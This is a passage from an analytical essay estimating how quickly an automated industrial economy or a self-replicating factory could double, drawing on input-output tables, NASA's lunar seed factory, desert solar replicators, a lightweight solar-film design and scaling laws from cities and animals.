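Older methods are even more useful. Input-output tables for the United States go back to 1947, and the Von Neumann rate calculated from them has more than halved since then. Over those decades industry replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of steel. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steelworks with a large crew and little equipment can be the better choice. The third part identifies 97 products comparable across the years and uses a computer to pick the best vintage for each. Combined with three of the four changes above, this gives a rate of 1.69 to 1.84 per year.

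Assuming full reinvestment, the author's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every 4 to 8 months. With the consumption formula from the first part, the doubling time becomes roughly 7 to 14 months.

The upper half of the range rests on weak evidence. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated how far engineers could lighten each kind of capital, and no measurements support those estimates. Comparing vintages is doubtful for machinery, because a product from 1987 and its successor from 2017 may have little in common except the name. The calculation also leaves out the rising cost of raw materials. Finally, the model holds production methods fixed once they are chosen, so growth is again exponential by assumption, but at a faster rate.

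### Factory accounts, robot wages and experience curves

Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 note for Forethought reaches a doubling time of about a year with much simpler arithmetic. They compare the value that American manufacturing added in 2022 with the physical capital it used, and give these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion. Both figures must be in trillions, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing can't account for only a five-thousandth of that.

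The slip doesn't affect the ratio, which is 0.48 per year. The note's formula for the doubling time inverts this ratio, but its text uses it correctly. At that rate, factories produce the value of their own capital in 2.1 years, which Davidson and Hadshar take as the doubling time. If new capital went to work immediately, compounding would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years. They then argue that working day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing labour, and that AI management could speed things up by a factor of two to four, giving a doubling time of a year or less.

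Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from the value of a robot's work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as skilled would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot maker already has a factory and spreads its cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to earn back its cost about ten times as fast. They therefore lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers. Elsewhere in the note, they put the initial doubling time at "a few years".

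A short payback time for robots mostly shows that robots would not be the bottleneck. Binder's cheaper robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy he models takes about a year to double because every new robot also needs more steelworks, power stations and buildings.

Binder's results and the factory estimate do not independently confirm each other. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of value added with capital, and both calculations use Bureau of Economic Analysis data.

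Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold before robots take over, if AI systems directed human workers. They multiply a factor of two for better individual work, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move into manual jobs. This looks much too high. The third part of Binder's series counts only about a third of the gap between average and top plants as something AI could close, which amounts to a gain of roughly 12% in manufacturing. Equipment also limits the gain, since running American machines every hour of the week would only about double their output. But even a smaller gain could mislead an observer, because output would follow an S-curve unrelated to the limits on machines building machines, rising quickly and then leveling off once firms had made the improvements.

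The note uses experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount ever made, to project later acceleration. If costs halve after m doublings of that total, and halving the cost of machines doubles their growth rate, then the growth rate g is proportional to N^(1/m). If the initial doubling time is one year, the growth rate takes 0.72 × m years to double. The middle column below gives Forethought's figures for m, and the last column applies this formula.

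| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Years until the growth rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Robots (an investment firm's estimate) | 1 | 0.7 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 0.7–1.8 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 2.2 |
| Energy | 2–10 | 1.4–7.2 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 0.7–7.2 |

Actual growth would accelerate more slowly than this because the formula ignores delays. With a one-year delay, cutting the cost of machines by three quarters raises the growth rate 2.3-fold instead of fourfold.

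More fundamentally, experience curves measure total cost, including wages. If steel became cheaper because mills needed fewer workers, the saving would be worth little to an economy with cheap robots. The American tables suggest that much past progress came from saving labour in this way, because the Von Neumann rate fell over decades in which most goods became cheaper to make. Engineers in an automated economy would have strong reasons to save capital instead, so the growth rate could well rise. But experience curves from an economy in which producers were trying to save labour are a poor guide to how fast it would rise.

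### Whether chips would hold everything up

In an input-output model, the economy can expand any sector by building more of the same, so the model may miss bottlenecks in products that very few firms know how to make. Advanced computer chips are the obvious candidate. A reader of the series objected that doubling chip production every year with current technology might be very hard and could slow the rest of the expansion.

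The author, posting as djbinder, replied that his growth rate describes an economy already arranged for fast growth. In such an economy, he said, chip plants would be a small share of all capital even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and planners could compensate for long lead times by building more plants. He also admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that there might be a bottleneck within one of his larger sectors.

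This answers the objection better for the long-run rate than for the early years. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* notes that the most advanced chips require lithography machines that weigh 180 tons, cost about $300 million each and come from a single company, ASML. It also argues that even a perfect AI engineer would need real production runs to find out why chips fail, because thousands of process steps interact in ways nobody fully understands. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced plant, which limits how quickly anyone can learn from the results.

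A shortage of skilled people would be easier to overcome than the length of production runs. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), conclude that the shortage will probably keep the world's chip plants from supplying more than 10³⁶ operations of total AI computing by 2034, although they still consider a large expansion plausible. AI that could do the work of chip engineers would remove much of that limit, but production runs would still take time.

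The effect of a chip shortage depends on how much computing a robot needs. Older types of chip, which don't require ASML's most advanced machines, might be enough for an excavator or a welding arm. djbinder concedes that if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, the cost could slow growth severely, though he expects falling computing costs to end the problem fairly soon. In that case growth would start slowly and speed up as chip production caught up, so a slow start wouldn't be evidence that the system was near its ceiling.

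## Engineering designs for self-replicating factories and solar power

Production accounts measure existing machines that people still run. Engineers have also designed systems that would copy themselves using soil and sunlight. Nobody has built a complete one, so these designs mainly show how much of such a system people have been able to specify. Most of the designers chose a growth rate at the outset, so their work is more informative about which parts the machines could make and which they would have to import.

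### A factory grown from a seed on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-tonne "seed". *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the factory as a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Some robots pave the ground by melting soil with focused sunlight, and others dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc. Inside, acid separates the soil into useful elements, casting machines and lasers turn these into parts, and assembly robots use the parts to extend the rim.

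The seed would use about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year. The team chose both the mass and the replication time. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it fell between earlier estimates for other designs. The subsystem masses added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, which the team took as tentative support for the 100-tonne figure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) presented the same design at a conference, calling it a "proof of principle" and its numbers "only crude estimates". The one-year replication time is therefore a target that the rough mass estimates did not rule out.

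The team offered two exponential growth curves. In the slower one, each factory spends a year building a copy of itself, which starts work when it is finished. In the faster one, all the factories work together and each new machine starts work as soon as it is built. After 18 working years, the slower curve reaches an output of 13 million tonnes a year. The faster one reaches 3.7 billion, close to what the team took to be the industrial output of all humanity.

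The machines are equally productive in both cases, so the delay accounts for the entire 280-fold gap. In the formula for delays, g = a × exp(−gT), a is 1 per year for both curves. Without a delay, g is also 1 per year. An average wait of about six months in an unfinished factory lowers g to 0.69.

In the team's table, each working year also equals two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in the dark half the time. The slower curve therefore doubles every two calendar years.

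Freitas and Gilbreath expected growth to stay exponential until the owners stopped it or the surroundings no longer allowed it. The owners would let the factory grow until it could meet demand, then switch it to making other goods. Two members of the study had objected that factories packed together on a surface soon run out of room, so only the outermost can keep multiplying. Freitas and Gilbreath replied that transport corridors could keep the inner ones supplied. They did not estimate what those corridors would require as the disc of factories widened.

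### Closure and the last few per cent

A system has full closure if it can make all of its own parts. Making a missing part usually requires adding a machine, which has parts of its own. If each part on the list of parts to make adds half a new part on average, the list doubles in length and stops growing. If each adds more than one, the list never ends. The world economy makes all its own machines, so full closure is clearly possible at that size. Freitas and Zachary write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

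The NASA team calculated closure for chemical elements only. The table shows how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every element in one kilogram of itself, for three assumed compositions.

| Assumed composition | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of factory |
|---|---|---|
| Everything US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Main non-fuel minerals used in the US | 28 | 1,631 kg |
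| The lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the mass. Nearly all the digging is for the rare elements in the last tenth. That digging would take mining robots and power away from growth, so Freitas and Zachary suggest that a lunar factory might do better to import the last 5% to 10%. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts". Typical ones are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

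A factory needs more than the right elements to make its own parts. Lunar soil is about a fifth silicon by weight, but turning that silicon into chips requires a chip plant. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, a rigorous proof of parts closure would begin with an inventory of every component in the seed, down to the screws and springs. The team argued that closure was plausible but did not compile this inventory. It also treated electronics separately from its main fabrication scheme.

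Several studies at the time estimated that space factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed. Even at 96%, the remaining 4% can determine the growth curve. A system that starts at 100 tonnes, doubles every year and must import 4% of the mass it adds needs 4 tonnes of imports in the first year, 8 in the second and 2,048 in the tenth.

If suppliers can deliver at most 40 tonnes a year, enough for 1,000 tonnes of new factory, the limit takes effect in the fifth year, when the system weighs 1,600 tonnes. It then adds 1,000 tonnes a year instead of doubling. After ten years it weighs 7,600 tonnes, compared with 102,400 tonnes if imports had kept up. Cutting the import share to 2% would delay this limit by only one year.

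If 5% of the equipment also wears out each year, growth stops at 20,000 tonnes, because replacements then use up all the imports. If the suppliers instead expand their deliveries by 10% a year, the system's growth rate eventually falls to 10% as well. In the long run, a system that makes 96% of itself can grow only as fast as the supply of the other 4%. Orders for imported parts would show this limit approaching, but growth figures would not, since the system doubles on schedule until the year deliveries fall short.

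Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, applies the same balance of additions and wear to a settlement in space. With 3,000 tonnes of new equipment a year, wear lengthens the time to reach the planned size from 9 years to about 13. With 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement never reaches that size. Turyshev tracks each class of equipment separately because extra structural steel can't replace a missing sensor or catalyst, and a total in tonnes wouldn't show the shortage.

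### Solar replicators for the desert

In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed an Earth-based design, a colony of small robots called auxons (from the Greek for "to grow") that would turn desert soil, air and sunlight into solar panels and more auxons. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe robots 10 to 30 centimetres long that run on a grid of electrified ceramic track, with about one for every ten square metres. Some dig, some carry soil to furnaces, and others shape and assemble the parts.

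The auxons would use only the ten most common elements in desert soil. Lackner and Wendt wanted to avoid processing much more material than the machines contained, since that would raise energy use and slow growth. The furnaces would separate the elements using carbon at up to 2,300°C, and the process would recycle its chemicals. Commercial smelters avoid such heat because it is expensive, but a colony with a large surplus of solar power might be able to use it.

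Lackner and Wendt assumed exponential growth with a doubling time of three to six months and expected people to end it. They told Bass in *Robot, Build Thyself* (1995) that the colony would stop growing at a built-in size limit and then send its power to the national grid, and that a radio signal could switch off the panels in an emergency. They had looked for a bottleneck or a law of nature that would make the scheme impossible and found none.

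Bass reports that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. But the 20 doublings in that time would produce a colony of only about 5,600 square kilometres, less than the area of Delaware. Covering North America takes 32 doublings, or 16 years at that pace. Doing it in ten years would require doubling in under four months, which is within the range Lackner and Wendt gave. Across that range, covering the continent would take 8 to 16 years.

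Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt never list the materials needed for the auxons or for their furnaces, sensors and chip plant. The design therefore has closure for the chemicals in its furnaces, but not for its machines. Hydrogen would leak easily at furnace temperatures and could explode in air. Other designers, including those of the lunar factory, have rejected the carbon process in favour of acid. Lackner and Wendt looked for a bottleneck in the physics and chemistry but did not establish whether ten elements are enough to build a working robot.

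### Space designs that begin without full closure

More recent designs mostly no longer require full closure at the start. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2017) propose landing about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years. The first machines could make only part of what they are built from, and people on Earth would control them. Each generation would make a larger share of the next, until the industry was autonomous and reached full closure.

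Metzger and colleagues expect exponential growth, partly because land and energy on the Moon are free. They also expect the industry to spread to the asteroid belt and beyond, so the expansion would not end when the Moon was full. While important parts still came from Earth, however, growth would depend on the landing schedule, so a slow start would be weak evidence of how fast the system could grow once it made those parts itself.

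Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, design a small spacecraft that could reproduce 70% of its mass and would carry the microchips for its copies, so the supply of chips on board would limit the number of copies. To make ten descendants, a probe would have to set out with three times its own mass in spare components, unless someone sent more. They present partial replication as useful in itself and as a step towards the exponential growth that full replication might allow.

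*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar factory made of 20-tonne modules. The factory recycles its chemicals, uses the simplest workable technology, and needs metals from asteroids to achieve full closure. Each module draws 2 megawatts from nuclear reactors, about six times as much power per tonne as the NASA seed, though both designs process lunar soil. Nobody has measured the energy needs of such a factory, and estimates this far apart leave its growth rate very uncertain.

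The share of output reinvested in growth can matter as much as the hardware. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a fleet of solar satellites around the Sun, built by factories on Mars that run on part of the fleet's power. If the factories receive 99% of the power, the remaining 1% reaches 10 to 100 terawatts after about 45 years. With 30%, exponential growth begins only after 115 years, and with 10% it doesn't begin within 125. Someone who watched the 30% case for a century could easily conclude that the system could not grow exponentially.

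### A solar grid that repays its energy in ten days

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers solar power, which every other machine needs. Binder asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy required to build another one. If this energy payback time is τ years, the growth rate can't exceed 1/τ.

With present technology, this limit is tight. In an all-electric economy that runs on today's solar farms, the power sector has a payback time of 1.6 years, so the growth rate can't exceed 0.64 per year. The whole economy would grow at 0.48 per year. Every other sector has a much shorter payback time, such as 19 days for steelmaking and 29 days for machine tools.

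Most of the mass of a present-day solar panel is there to keep it working outdoors for about 25 years. Fast growth makes that durability wasteful, as it does for other capital, so Binder designs a solar film for one year of service. The film is less than a tenth of a millimetre thick and rolls out over the ground like the plastic sheeting that farmers use. Steel staples hold it in place, and the film and staples together weigh 100 grams per square metre.

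Two layers of perovskite, crystals that absorb light strongly, generate the current. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules, about half of it for the plastic. At a sunny site with an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the film delivers about 40 watts per square metre, after allowing for 25% efficiency and a further fifth lost to dust, heat and wiring. At that rate, it generates as much energy as was used to make it in a little over a day.

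Power at night comes from iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge. The ore costs almost nothing to obtain. The first charge takes the most energy, because fresh ore needs more energy to become metal than the rust does in later cycles. The batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion cells, but lithium-ion cells contain about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored.

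The table gives Binder's figures for the energy required per watt delivered to the user, for a system with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line. The last column is the energy required divided by 0.0864 MJ, the energy one watt supplies in a day.

| Component | Energy to build it (MJ per watt) | Days of output |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
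| Iron-air storage | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Moving the electricity takes more energy than generating and storing it combined, so the payback time depends heavily on distance. Better chemistry could shorten the payback time to no less than about 3.4 days, the limit if every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum. The large improvement over present solar farms comes from using far less material, a reduction engineers can make only once.

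### Adding the factories and the waiting time

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a growth rate of 35 per year, but that payback time leaves out the energy needed to build smelters, film plants and trucks. In a slow-growing economy this omission hardly matters, because the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of output. In an economy growing at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so each product accounts for a larger share of the energy used to build the machines.

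Binder's aluminium smelting cell shows the calculation. Building the cell takes 2.6 million MJ, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 million. The cell has therefore handled as much energy as went into it after about 16 days. Aluminium accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days of payback time. Multiplying 3 days by 16 gives 48, and adding up the same product for all the processes gives a total of 154, in units of days squared. With g per day, the energy payback time becomes 10.4 + 154g. Since g can't exceed one divided by the payback time, its upper limit satisfies

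10.4g + 154g² = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or 20 per year, which is a doubling time of 13 days. At that speed the factories add about 8 days to the payback time.

Delays lower the maximum growth rate further, to 16 per year, which is a doubling time of 16 days. Materials spend an average of 2.4 days in processing and installation, and Binder expects most factories to take two to three weeks to build.

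Two to three weeks is very fast for building a factory; even Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. The last two rows below apply Binder's method to longer construction times, with the energy for each factory spread evenly over its construction.

| Time to build a factory | Upper limit on growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No delays at all | 20 | 13 days |
| Two to three weeks | 16 | 16 days |
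| 168 days | 8 | 32 days |
| One year | 5 | 51 days |

Even with one-year construction, the energy system could double about seven times a year. In Binder's own check, replacing his lightweight factories with the amounts of capital that American industry uses today raises the doubling time from 13 days to 32. The claim that solar power could double within a month or two is therefore much safer than the figure of 16 days.

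### What the energy limit leaves out

The payback time for a single product gives only an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow, and the real rate can be far lower. In Binder's fossil-fuel economy, the tightest limit from any single sector is 9.0 per year, for oil and gas, but the whole economy can grow at only 1.15 per year. Growth requires steel, machine tools, trucks and energy all at once, and producing each one uses some of the others' output.

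If energy were free and everything else stayed the same, the economy's growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, which means doubling every five and a half months with full reinvestment and no delays. Cheaper energy from the solar film couldn't raise growth above that rate. The film's main benefit would be to let a solar-powered economy grow about as fast as a fossil-fuelled one, instead of less than half as fast.

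To double in weeks, an economy would need to redesign all its other capital just as drastically. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow it much, but considers robots, vehicles and chips harder to judge because their supply chains are longer. Chips are also among the vitamin parts a lunar factory might have to import.

Several components of the solar system are unproven at the scale or lifetime it requires:

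- **Perovskite film.** Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency. The design assumes 25% for mass-produced film that survives a year outdoors.
- **Moisture barrier.** The film needs a faster coating method than the one that makers of flexible electronics use today.
- **Battery catalyst.** Researchers have run it for hundreds of hours, and a year has 8,760. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency to about 50%.
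- **Factories.** Claude estimated the size and construction time of 36 kinds of plant. Most are up to six times lighter than their nearest present-day equivalents.

A shorter service life would matter little while the system was doubling every few weeks, because most of the equipment would always be new. It would matter more once growth slowed. Replacing the whole grid every year would take about 3% of the power it produces, not counting the factories. If the equipment lasted only three months, replacement would take about 11%.

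### How fast living things copy themselves

Some organisms replicate much faster than any of these designs would. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, give a doubling time of 20 minutes for the gut bacterium *E. coli* and about 10 minutes for *Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest known. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in less than 48 hours, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

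The usual objection is that fast replicators are simple. Binder notes that algae can double in a couple of hours but can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. Fast bacteria also get some of their parts from outside. *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes in a rich broth that supplies ready-made amino acids, the building blocks of its proteins. Engineers would call these vitamin parts, meaning parts that a replicator is given instead of making itself. Mehta and Kondev estimate that a cell without such a supply gets only about a tenth as much growth from each unit of energy.

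Some bacteria in the rock beneath the sea floor take years to double. Mehta and Kondev explain that an organism there is limited by the time it needs to collect enough energy for a copy of itself, which amounts to an energy payback time. Well-fed cells are limited by the speed of chemical reactions, but physics alone barely constrains that speed. Mehta and Kondev's estimates of the minimum doubling time for these cells range from ten seconds to thousands of years, depending on how much energy the reactions need to start.

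Replication time may also depend on size. In their book, Freitas and Merkle plot replication time against mass and find that it rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long. They place the auxons, NASA's lunar factory and a 443-tonne space probe close to this line, but the fit is loose. Scaling up from a 20-kilogram auxon that doubles in 139 days gives 3.2 years for the factory, whose designers assumed one year, and 4.6 years for the probe, whose designer assumed 54. All three replication times are also designers' estimates, since none of these machines has ever copied itself.

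## Which costs rise with size and what curve each one produces

In Freitas and Merkle's comparison of self-replicating machines, a design twice as heavy takes about 19% longer to copy itself. A single expanding system that slowed down in the same way would never grow exponentially. But they compared separate designs, and a large system could consist of many small factories, each copying itself as fast as the first. Whether growth slows depends on which costs rise as the whole system gets bigger.

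On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A fixed construction delay makes the line less steep but leaves it straight. The line bends downward only if some cost takes a larger share of output as the system expands.

### Delays that lengthen with distance

Transport delays grow with the size of the system if materials have to travel further. A container ship covers roughly 800 kilometres a day, so a voyage halfway round the world takes about 25 days. In the solar power system described in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, materials pass through two or three transport links between the mine and the finished solar field. Three voyages of this maximum length would add about 75 days to the time between mining and completion.

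Those 75 days lower the growth rate from 0.53 to 0.49 per year for machines that already wait six months and could grow at 0.69 per year without delays. The same voyages lengthen the solar system's doubling time from 16 days to about six weeks. Transport time therefore matters mainly to systems that already grow very fast. The effect is limited because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Once the longest voyages are routine, the delay stops growing and the line on the logarithmic plot is straight again, but less steep.

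### One equation for many penalties

A single equation covers many size penalties. Let output rise with the system's size N to the power b, and let upkeep cost a fixed amount per unit of size:

dN/dt = aN^b − cN

Here a and c are constants. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) derives the equation for a city of N residents, whose income is proportional to N^b. The city spends a fixed amount maintaining each existing resident and uses the rest to add new ones. In a build-out, N is the number of machines.

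With b = 1, growth is exponential at the rate a − c. With b = 3/4, doubling the system raises output by only 68% while upkeep doubles, so upkeep eventually absorbs everything. Growth stops where the two terms are equal, which gives the ceiling

K = (a/c)^(1/(1−b))

The yearly increase peaks when one more unit adds exactly as much output as its upkeep uses, or abN^(b−1) = c. This inflection is at b^(1/(1−b)) times the ceiling. For b = 3/4, that is 0.75⁴, or about 32% of the ceiling.

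The table compares several exponents with the logistic curve. Every system starts at 1% of its ceiling with a growth rate of 0.69 per year.

| Exponent b | Fall in growth rate after one doubling | Fall at 10% of ceiling | Size at inflection | Years to inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33% | 76% | 25% of K | 15.3 |
| 2/3 | 26% | 68% | 30% of K | 13.6 |
| 3/4 | 23% | 64% | 32% of K | 12.6 |
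| 9/10 | 18% | 56% | 35% of K | 11.1 |
| Logistic curve | 1% | 9% | 50% of K | 6.6 |

A system with b below 1 never grows exponentially. Its growth rate falls noticeably within the first doubling, long before the inflection, while a logistic system shows almost no slowing that early.

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to b. Suppose upkeep takes 5% of the system's size each year and growth again starts at 0.69. The ceiling is then about 220 times the starting size for b = 1/2, 48,000 times for b = 3/4, and 500 billion times for b = 9/10. For b = 3/4, the system is 47 times its starting size after ten years, compared with about 1,000 times under exponential growth, and its doubling time has tripled to three years. At that point the inflection is still 95 years away. For most of that time upkeep hardly matters, and size grows roughly as time to the power 1/(1−b), which is the fourth power for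 b = 3/4 and the square for b = 1/2.

With b above 1, growth is superexponential. At b = 1.15 and an initial doubling time of one year, ten doublings take 6.3 years, and the formula reaches infinity after 9.7. Upkeep then limits small systems instead of large ones, because a system that starts too small can't cover it and shrinks.

### Exponents from animals and supply networks

The 3/4 figure comes from biology, where an animal's energy use rises roughly with the 3/4 power of its mass. In *A general basis for quarter-power scaling in animals*, Banavar, Moses and colleagues (2010) explain this by the time deliveries spend in transit. Blood carries oxygen from the heart to every part of the body, and in their model the amount in transit cannot exceed a fixed share of the animal's volume. A larger animal has longer routes, so each delivery takes up part of that share for longer.

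In a three-dimensional body, the length of a route rises with the cube root of mass. If blood flows at the same speed in every animal, deliveries can rise at most with mass divided by its cube root, or mass to the power 2/3. Blood may flow faster in larger animals, but Banavar and colleagues show that its speed can rise at most with the twelfth root of mass, which raises the maximum exponent to 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4. For a network on flat ground, the same argument gives exponents of 1/2 at constant speed and 2/3 at the fastest permitted speed.

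Banavar and colleagues suggest that the model also applies to engineered networks with a single source, and they compare an animal's smallest blood vessels with the "last mile" of a power grid. But an industrial build-out would have thousands of sources, such as mines and power stations, and they expect exponents closer to 1 in organisms without a central network. An industrial system can also put a larger share of its capital into trucks and ships as distances grow. This leaves a smaller share for everything else, but it removes the fixed limit on goods in transit that the exponent depends on.

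*Universal growth scaling law determined by dimensionality* (Zhao, 2022) proposes a law with an exponent of 2/3 for flat systems and 3/4 for three-dimensional ones. Published measurements are close to these values, at 0.67 for plant growth in grasslands and forests, 0.75 for brain size against body mass, and 0.69 for the density of public schools against population density. However, the derivation is inconsistent because it makes both the stock of resources and the mass of consumers proportional to the same volume, which would give an exponent of 1. Zhao also exempts just-in-time manufacturing, where goods can flow more efficiently in larger systems. By Zhao's account, the exponent is 1 if delivery time stays constant as the system grows, and above 1 if delivery time falls.

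Dalgaard and Strulik also apply network theory to electricity, arguing that electricity use per person rises with capital per person to a power between 1/2 and 3/4, depending on the efficiency of the grid. *Energy Distribution and Economic Growth* (Elliott, Sun and Xu, 2014) sets out to test this with data from Chinese cities. Even a good fit would not prove that the grid limits growth, since richer places may own more capital that uses little power, such as housing.

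### Exponents from cities

Cities provide the best measurements of a large man-made system at different sizes. Bettencourt and colleagues compared hundreds of cities, each with others in the same country or region, and found three groups of exponents. Housing, jobs and household electricity use rise in proportion to population, infrastructure rises more slowly, and income and invention rise faster.

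| Quantity | Exponent | Change per resident when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Length of electrical cables, Germany | 0.87 | −9% |
| Electrical losses in the network | 1.11 | +8% |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | +9% |
| GDP, China | 1.15 | +11% |
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | +21% |

Bettencourt (2013) reports that the exponents for social quantities such as wages and inventions typically lie about 0.15 above 1.

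Bettencourt and colleagues conclude in their 2007 paper that cities driven by economies of scale must eventually stop growing, while cities driven by innovation can accelerate. The first claim doesn't follow from the figures for roads and cables. An exponent below 1 slows growth when it describes income, but roads and cables are costs. If income rises in proportion to size and cable costs rise more slowly, a larger city has more left over to invest. The measurements are therefore evidence against a size penalty in local networks, except for electrical losses, which Bettencourt and colleagues attribute to imperfect grid design.

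The accelerating case has some historical support. New York's population growth sped up in several bursts separated by brief slowdowns, and an exponent of 1.09 fits them well. Bettencourt and colleagues interpret each burst as the effect of a major innovation that restarted the growth curve before resources ran short. Avoiding collapse would require such innovations at ever shorter intervals.

The prediction of infinite growth at a finite date assumes that income per person rises as a power of population. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) considers a version in which it rises with the logarithm of population instead, so growth still accelerates but never reaches infinity at a finite date. City data can hardly distinguish the two, because over a hundredfold range of city sizes, a logarithmic curve that matches the 0.15 power at both ends differs from it by only about 6% in the middle.

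There are stronger reasons not to apply 1.15 to a build-out. The figure comes from comparing cities at one date, not from following a single economy as it grows. Cities also buy their steel, fuel and food from elsewhere, so the comparison leaves out most of the mines and power stations where size penalties would arise. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the gain to contact between people, who exchange more knowledge in a larger city. Machines on a shared network might have that advantage at any size, in which case expansion would add little to it. Bettencourt and West (2010), in *A unified theory of urban living*, were unsure whether the pattern holds in cities that develop extremely fast, and a city in a build-out would develop faster than any of those.

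### Sending all the power to one place

A longer power line loses more electricity unless its cables are thicker, so beyond a certain distance the material needed rises faster than the length. For Binder's solar design with storage, *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the energy payback time at 4.3 days if the users are next to the panels, 4.8 days at 100 kilometres, 10.4 at 1,000 and 28.4 at 3,000. Without storage, it would be 43 days at 3,000 kilometres, because the line would have to be thick enough to carry the noon peak.

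Suppose all the industry stands in one place, surrounded by a growing disc of solar film. New film can go only at the rim, so the distance to the rim determines the payback time of each addition. That distance rises with the square root of the disc's area. The energy needed for the film implies that it delivers about 29 watts per square metre to a user 100 kilometres away and 20 to one 3,000 kilometres away. The table covers discs of increasing radius and leaves out factories and construction time.

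| Distance to rim | Area comparable to | Power delivered | Payback time at rim | Advance of rim per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | Belgium | 0.9 TW | 4.8 days | 10 km |
| 500 km | Turkey | 22 TW | 7.2 days | 35 km |
| 1,000 km | India | 86 TW | 10.4 days | 48 km |
| 3,000 km | Africa | 660 TW | 28.4 days | 53 km |

The last column is calculated from the growth rate. If the system grows at 1/τ per day, where τ is the payback time, its radius R grows at half that rate, or R/(2τ) kilometres a day. While the disc is small, transmission adds little to the payback time, so the rim speeds up as the radius increases and growth is almost exponential. Beyond 1,000 kilometres, the payback time rises about as fast as the radius, so the rim advances at a nearly constant speed.

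If a disc's radius grows at constant speed, its area grows with the square of time. This corresponds to b = 1/2 in the power-law equation, because when the payback time is proportional to √N, dN/dt is proportional to N/√N, or √N. The effective exponent in the table falls from about 0.8 between the first and third rows to about 0.5 between the third and fourth, so no single value of b would fit the whole expansion.

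The rest of an economy could not grow nearly this fast, and the slower an economy grows, the less distance affects it. With free energy, Binder's economy could grow at 1.5 per year, so everything except energy takes about 0.67 years to reproduce. Adding the energy payback time and inverting the sum gives a growth rate within 7% of his results for both fossil fuels and present-day solar farms. By this rough rule, moving the rim from 100 to 3,000 kilometres would lower the whole economy's growth rate by 9%, from 1.47 to 1.34 per year.

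Most of the transmission penalty disappears if each region uses its own power. A disc 100 kilometres in radius has a payback time of at most 4.8 days, however many other discs there are. Goods would still have to move between regions, but that takes little energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows 0.3 megajoules to carry a kilogram of material 1,000 kilometres, compared with 13 megajoules to make a kilogram of steel and 76 to make a kilogram of aluminium. The penalty would return only if a large user, such as a giant computing centre, had to be in one place.

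### Expansion only at the edge

Crowding can produce the same curve even if transmission uses no resources. If the factories in the middle of a disc have no room to build, only those at the rim can build more, and the length of the rim rises with the square root of the disc's area. This again gives b = 1/2, so size grows with the square of time. In three dimensions, such as a cloud of space factories that could expand only at its surface, b would be 2/3 and size would grow with the cube of time.

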